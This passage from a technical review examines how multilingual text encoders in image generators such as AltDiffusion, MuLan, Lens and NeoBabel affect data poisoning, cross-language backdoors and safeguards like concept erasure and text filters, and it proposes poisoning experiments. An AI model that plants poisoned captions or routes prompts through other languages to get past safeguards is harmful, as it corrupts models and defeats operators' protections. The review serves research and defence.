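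Removing the English captions requires another round of fine-tuning. A control run should remove the same number of unrelated captions, to check that any change comes from losing the dog captions in particular. Testing prompts for unrelated concepts requires no new training, because the researchers can use the poisoned model they already have. They should give the same prompts to a model fine-tuned only on the clean pairs. If cats appear only in the poisoned model's pictures of guitars, they would have to come from the poison.

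## Multilingual encoders and what they change for security

Kakebayashi and Mori protected Indonesian and Japanese by retraining an English-centric encoder, which requires new data for each language. Other researchers have extended image generators to many languages at once by training multilingual encoders to imitate CLIP, connecting such encoders to a generator through a small adapter, aligning encoders without translated text, or translating prompts into English. They measured image quality and language coverage, not resistance to attack, so most of the security claims below are inferences.

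### Training a multilingual encoder to imitate CLIP

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AltCLIP*, replaced CLIP's text encoder with XLM-R, a language model that had learned from text in many languages. They first trained XLM-R on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. For each pair, the original CLIP encoder reads the English sentence $a$ and XLM-R reads the other sentence $b$, usually a translation. Training then minimises the mean squared error between their summary vectors:

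$$L(\varphi,W)=\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)}\left[\frac{1}{d}\left\|W\,s_\varphi(b)-t(a)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $t(a)$ is CLIP's summary vector with $d$ entries, $s_\varphi(b)$ is XLM-R's vector at its start marker, and $W$ is an added layer that gives the two vectors the same number of entries. CLIP's weights stay fixed. If the loss is small, the Chinese sentence for "a photo of a dog" gets nearly the same vector as CLIP gives the English sentence, and that vector already matches pictures of dogs. This stage needs no images.

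The training text consisted of 36 million sentence pairs. In a second stage, the researchers trained the new encoder on two million captioned images, using CLIP's usual loss and keeping the image encoder fixed. The table shows how often the model picks the right label for a photograph from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the labels in English or Chinese.

| Training | English labels (%) | Chinese labels (%) |
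|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 1.9 |
| English sentences paired with English | 53.8 | 12.8 |
| English paired with machine-translated Chinese | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Both | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| Both, plus 5 million human translations | 74.7 | 58.2 |
| The same, plus captioned images | 74.5 | 59.6 |

Most of the gain in Chinese comes from text alone. The row with only machine translations shows that an encoder that isn't trained on English loses much of CLIP's ability in English. The human translations helped in both languages, perhaps because they covered more concepts. A word missing from the sentence pairs may get a poor vector even if the language as a whole looks well aligned.

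The loss compares only one vector per sentence, while the U-Net uses a whole sequence. XLM-R also splits text differently from CLIP, so its token vectors do not line up with those the U-Net was trained on. The U-Net therefore has to be adapted to the new encoder. To build AltDiffusion, the multilingual version of Stable Diffusion used in several of the tests above, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a new encoder to imitate the one in Stable Diffusion v2. They then retrained the key and value matrices of the U-Net's cross-attention layers on captions in 18 languages, including 1.8 billion not in English, and finally retrained the whole U-Net. This took about 19 days on 64 graphics processors.

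Ye and colleagues compared AltDiffusion with Stable Diffusion v2.1 behind an automatic translator. AltDiffusion's images were more similar to the prompts in all 18 languages, as measured by a multilingual CLIP model, but Stable Diffusion with translated prompts had better FID in 17 of them. The similarity scores are not good evidence that AltDiffusion handles other languages better than a translator does, because something other than translation errors must account for much of the difference. AltDiffusion also led in English, where nothing had to be translated, by 0.324 to 0.291, a larger lead than in nine of the other languages.

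Human ratings provide better evidence. Annotators preferred AltDiffusion in all 17 languages other than English, based on 50 prompts per language about local food, festivals, art and similar subjects. Its share of preferences ranged from 51% in Turkish to 77% in Chinese. Such subjects can easily lose meaning in translation, so the advantage would probably be smaller for a prompt like "a photo of a dog".

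### A small adapter

Xing and colleagues' method, MuLan, keeps both a multilingual encoder and the image generator fixed and trains only an adapter with fewer than 20 million weights to connect them. For Stable Diffusion, the adapter is a one-layer transformer with a set of learned query vectors. Each query collects information from the encoder's output, and together they produce a sequence that the U-Net can use in place of CLIP's.

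The adapter learns from English captions with the ordinary noise-prediction loss. It works in other languages only if the encoder already maps translations to similar vectors. Three multilingual or partly multilingual language models without this alignment (LLaMA 2, mT5 and XLM-R) failed completely on non-English prompts after the same English training. Encoders aligned through translated text reached an average CLIP similarity of 33.2 to 34.7 in five languages, and encoders aligned through captioned images reached 36.1 and 37.8. MultiFusion relied on the same principle when it connected its language model to Stable Diffusion using only English captions.

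Training the adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1 took 12 hours on eight graphics processors. The table compares three ways to give Stable Diffusion 1.5 a prompt. The last two columns show VQAScore, for which GPT-4o judges whether an image shows what the caption describes.

| Prompt language | Similarity: untranslated | Similarity: Google Translate | Similarity: MuLan | VQAScore: Google Translate | VQAScore: MuLan |
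|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.6 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| French | 34.2 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| German | 31.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Japanese | 26.9 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Korean | 24.6 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Russian | 23.0 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Arabic | 24.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Hindi | 26.8 | 33.1 | 35.6 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The adapter recovers most of what the English-centric encoder loses. But the claim that other languages nearly match English depends on similarity scores, which Xing and colleagues computed with the same model that MuLan takes its text encoder from. Arabic almost equals English in similarity, but its VQAScore is little more than half that of English. The low German score suggests that the captions or GPT-4o's judgments also vary by language, so comparisons within a row are safer. In Hindi, Google Translate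 does better than MuLan by VQAScore but worse by similarity.

### Alignment without paired data

AltCLIP needs translated sentences, and MuLan needs an already aligned encoder. For languages with little translated text, Chung and colleagues developed uCLIP, which uses English as a bridge between two fixed models, CLIP and a multilingual sentence encoder. Training adjusts only two small projections, with 1.7 million weights in total, that map both models' vectors into a shared space.

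Suppose the training data contain the English sentence "a dog on a beach". CLIP turns it into a vector $e$, which the method compares with a store of image vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$. It then forms a weighted average of them:

$$\bar v=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\exp(\cos(e,v_k)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(e,v_j)/T)}\,v_k$$

Pictures that resemble the English sentence carry the most weight in this average. The multilingual encoder also reads the sentence and forms the same kind of average over a store of sentences in other languages. Training pulls the projections of the two averages together, and does the same with the projections of the two English vectors. Nobody has paired any picture with a Finnish or Czech sentence.

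Because the matches are only approximate, the method adds random noise to the vectors so that training aligns neighbourhoods instead of exact points. Without the noise, the share of images whose correct caption ranked in the top ten fell from 53.2% to 32.6%, averaged over the five test languages. The method also depends on a sentence encoder that already places translations near each other. If that encoder represents a language badly, the average for "a dog on a beach" will include the wrong sentences.

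Chung and colleagues tested uCLIP on retrieval and image classification but not image generation. For now, their results are evidence that summary vectors can be aligned with few resources, but not that a generator would produce the right images from them. uCLIP's projection also produces only one vector per sentence, so a U-Net would still need something like MuLan's adapter to turn that vector into a usable sequence.

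### Translating the prompt first

Translating prompts before they reach the generator requires no training. As the table shows, Google Translate raised the similarity score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 23.0 to 37.4 in Russian and from 24.6 to 36.4 in Korean. The main drawback is lost meaning. Ye and colleagues give the example of the Chinese painter Qi Baishi, whose name a translator may render as "white stone". Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025), who developed the multilingual generator NeoBabel, mention the Dutch word *gezellig*, which combines cosiness, company and belonging.

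Translation also takes time. On an older graphics card, Chung and colleagues found that translation took 459 of the 480 milliseconds needed to encode a query, whereas uCLIP needed 24 milliseconds in total. This delay matters for a search engine but less for a generator that needs several seconds per image, although a large translation model also takes up memory.

Translating prompts into English has the most predictable effect on a corruption gap. If the translator turns a Japanese prompt into "a photo of a dog", the U-Net receives the same vectors as it would for an English user who typed that phrase, so the attack succeeds equally often for both. An English text filter can also check the translated prompt if the service runs the filter after translation and the translator has kept the meaning.

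### Generators built on language models

Many image generators from 2025 and 2026 use a large language model to encode the prompt, and such models can often converse in dozens of languages. The developers' results only partly support the expectation that the generators can handle the same languages.

#### Lens

In *Lens*, the Microsoft Lens Team (2026) trained a generator with 3.8 billion weights on 800 million images. GPT-4.1 wrote a detailed English caption for each image, averaging 109 words. The text encoder is GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, and its weights stay fixed. Lens combines the vectors from four of GPT-OSS's 24 layers and passes them to a transformer that processes text and image together.

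On OneIG, a benchmark for prompt following, style and text in images, Lens scored 0.557 in English and 0.525 in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 0.539 and 0.548, while FLUX.2-Klein from Black Forest Labs fell from 0.532 to 0.430. Lens therefore follows Chinese prompts fairly well despite its English captions. However, OneIG also tests whether a model can draw written text, so a lower Chinese score may reflect badly drawn characters. In addition, by default a separate language model, GPT-5.5, rewrites each request as a detailed prompt before Lens uses it. If this step was active in the Chinese test, GPT-5.5 accounts for some of Lens's Chinese score.

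A smaller experiment better isolates the encoder's effect. The team trained four versions of a small generator on the same 130 million English captions, using GPT-OSS or one of three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 as the encoder. They concluded that stronger encoders help the generator follow prompts in languages missing from its captions. But the published curve averages results for English, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish, so it would also rise if an encoder improved only English. The experiment does not cover Indonesian or Turkish.

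The result seems to conflict with MuLan, where unaligned language models failed after English-only training. Lens used newer language models, trained its generator on many more captions, and adjusted the whole image transformer instead of a small adapter. Any of these differences could explain why some alignment emerged without a separate step, but neither team tested them one at a time.

#### NeoBabel

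Derakhshani and colleagues instead trained their model, NeoBabel, on captions in six languages. NeoBabel starts from Google's language model Gemma 2 and has no separate text encoder. One transformer with two billion weights processes both the words and a grid of image tokens, and learns to fill in image tokens hidden during training. An image model generated most of the English captions, and translation software produced versions in Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian, bringing the collection to 124 million image-caption pairs.

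The researchers also translated DPG-Bench, a set of long, descriptive prompts, and had people check and correct the translations. Higher scores mean the images match the prompts better.

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese | Persian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o, 1.3 billion weights | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Janus Pro, 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
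| BLIP3-o, 8 billion | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| NeoBabel, 2 billion | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

BLIP3-o and Janus Pro build on multilingual language models, and Derakhshani and colleagues attribute the models' decline outside English to English-only image training data. That is plausible, but they also suspect that Janus Pro had some Chinese data, and the models differ in many other ways. NeoBabel has the smallest gaps between languages, though it still scores 0.12 lower in Hindi than in English. The comparison may favor NeoBabel slightly, because Gemini models translated both the test prompts and part of its training data. The paper's claim that multilingual ability is not a trade-off is too strong, because NeoBabel scores lower in English than the two larger models, and the researchers did not train an English-only version of the same size for comparison.

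In tests with harmful prompts by Leng and colleagues, Janus Pro's unsafe score in Chinese was only about a third of its English score. On these harmless descriptions, its Chinese score is 60% of its English score. Poor comprehension of Chinese therefore probably explains part of the drop in unsafe images, although the two tests used different prompts and scales.

### What better alignment does to poison and safeguards

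A single inequality describes why alignment could both help and harm security. For any fixed image generator, there is some number $M$, the most that its noise prediction can change per unit of change in the prompt's vectors, such that

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(p_\ell)\big)-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(p_{\mathrm{en}})\big)\right\|\;\le\;M\,\left\|\tau(p_\ell)-\tau(p_{\mathrm{en}})\right\|$$

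If the encoder $\tau$ gives an English prompt and its translation nearly the same vectors, the generator must treat them nearly alike. This holds for a clean generator, a poisoned one and one with an erased concept, although each has its own $M$. Alignment therefore extends to the other language whatever the generator has learned from English captions, whether a correct link, a false one or a safeguard.

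#### Where alignment should help

Multilingual encoders help most clearly with concepts that a model represents weakly in some languages. An untranslated Russian prompt reaches a similarity of 23.0, while the same prompt reaches 37.9 through MuLan, so MuLan probably also gives the generator a larger margin between the requested object and others. If small margins cause the corruption gap, alignment should narrow it. The effect of encoder retraining in Indonesian and Japanese fits this explanation, which also implies that the gap could persist in a multilingual generator for languages such as Hindi, where comprehension is still weaker.

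A multilingual encoder should also extend safeguards defined in English to other languages. If an operator erases "guitar" using the English word, and the Hebrew word has nearly the same vectors, the Hebrew prompt should stop producing guitars too. A filter that reads the generator's own embeddings would benefit in the same way, but a separate text filter would not, because its errors come from its own encoder and training data.

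#### Where alignment could do harm

A better encoder would remove the accidental protection that Stable Diffusion 3.5 had against harmful Chinese prompts. An operator who adds languages to a generator should therefore retest the safeguards in each of those languages, even if the generator's weights have not changed.

Alignment could also widen the effect of poisoned captions written in other languages. In the linear model of the previous section, poisoning changes the weights along the vector of the poisoned caption, and its effect on a tested prompt is measured by the dot product of the caption and prompt vectors. Because the dot product is symmetric, an encoder that aligns Hindi and English lets poisoned captions in either language affect prompts in the other. A company that reviews only its English training data could then miss the source of a fault that appears in English.

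The risk of poisoned captions depends on the training data. MuLan and Lens learned only from English captions, so attackers have little opportunity to poison their image data in other languages. AltDiffusion learned from 1.8 billion captions in other languages, far too many for people to check. NeoBabel translated its English captions, so one false caption can become six.

Replacing captions automatically may offer some protection against the attack in Kakebayashi and Mori's experiment, which depends on false text staying attached to an image. If GPT-4.1 or another image model writes a new caption, a picture of a cat labelled "a photo of a dog" should get a caption about a cat. Lens and NeoBabel used recaptioning to get richer descriptions, and neither paper tests it as a defence. Recaptioning would not stop pictures altered to deceive the captioning model, or poisoned data introduced when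 somebody later fine-tunes the generator with their own captions.

### Planted associations that cross languages

The evidence that backdoors can spread between languages comes from text-generating models, not image generators. *TuBA*, the backdoor study mentioned earlier, reports attack success rates above 90% in many languages whose training data the attacker had not touched. But a small 2026 test on other language models found no transfer.

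These results need not contradict each other. They come from different models, and the BLOOM results suggest that transfer also depends on how well a model covers each language. A small test may also miss an effect that appears only in certain languages or with more poison. Researchers would have to run the same attack, with the same amount of poisoned data, on both sets of models to find out which difference matters. High transfer has been shown to be possible, but it has not yet been shown to be a general property of multilingual models.

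Applying findings about poisoned language models to image generators requires a further inference. Lens keeps its text encoder fixed while the generator trains, so poisoned image data can change what the model generates from the encoder's vectors, but not how it encodes Hindi or French. NeoBabel processes text and images with the same weights, so poisoned pairs could alter how it processes both. NeoBabel is therefore more like a poisoned language model, although it does not generate text or learn about it directly.

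MuLan provides some indirect evidence that associations learned in English can be reached from other languages. Xing and colleagues attached their adapters to versions of Stable Diffusion that other people had fine-tuned, and to LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that teach a generator a style or subject. The combinations worked with prompts in several languages. But many LoRAs change an image's style regardless of the prompt, so this does not show that a false link between one word and one object would carry over to other languages.

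### The missing poisoning test

No published study appears to repeat the ten-language poisoning experiment on a generator with a multilingual encoder. The longer versions of Kakebayashi and Mori's work may include such a test, but the available descriptions do not mention one.

AltDiffusion would be a good model for such a test. It is based on Stable Diffusion v2.1, and its 18 languages include all ten from the original experiment except Indonesian. If training on a language protects it, Japanese and Turkish prompts should resist English poison about as well as English ones, while Indonesian prompts should remain more vulnerable. If all three languages improve equally, a general change in the encoder or the U-Net would be the more likely reason.

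MuLan would allow a comparison that takes less compute, since it has adapters for both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Researchers could poison one U-Net with English captions, then test it with its original encoder and again with the multilingual encoder and adapter. They would first have to check that English prompts produce the planted error equally often in both setups. Otherwise, a low error rate for Japanese prompts might only mean that the adapter's vectors differ from those the poison targeted.
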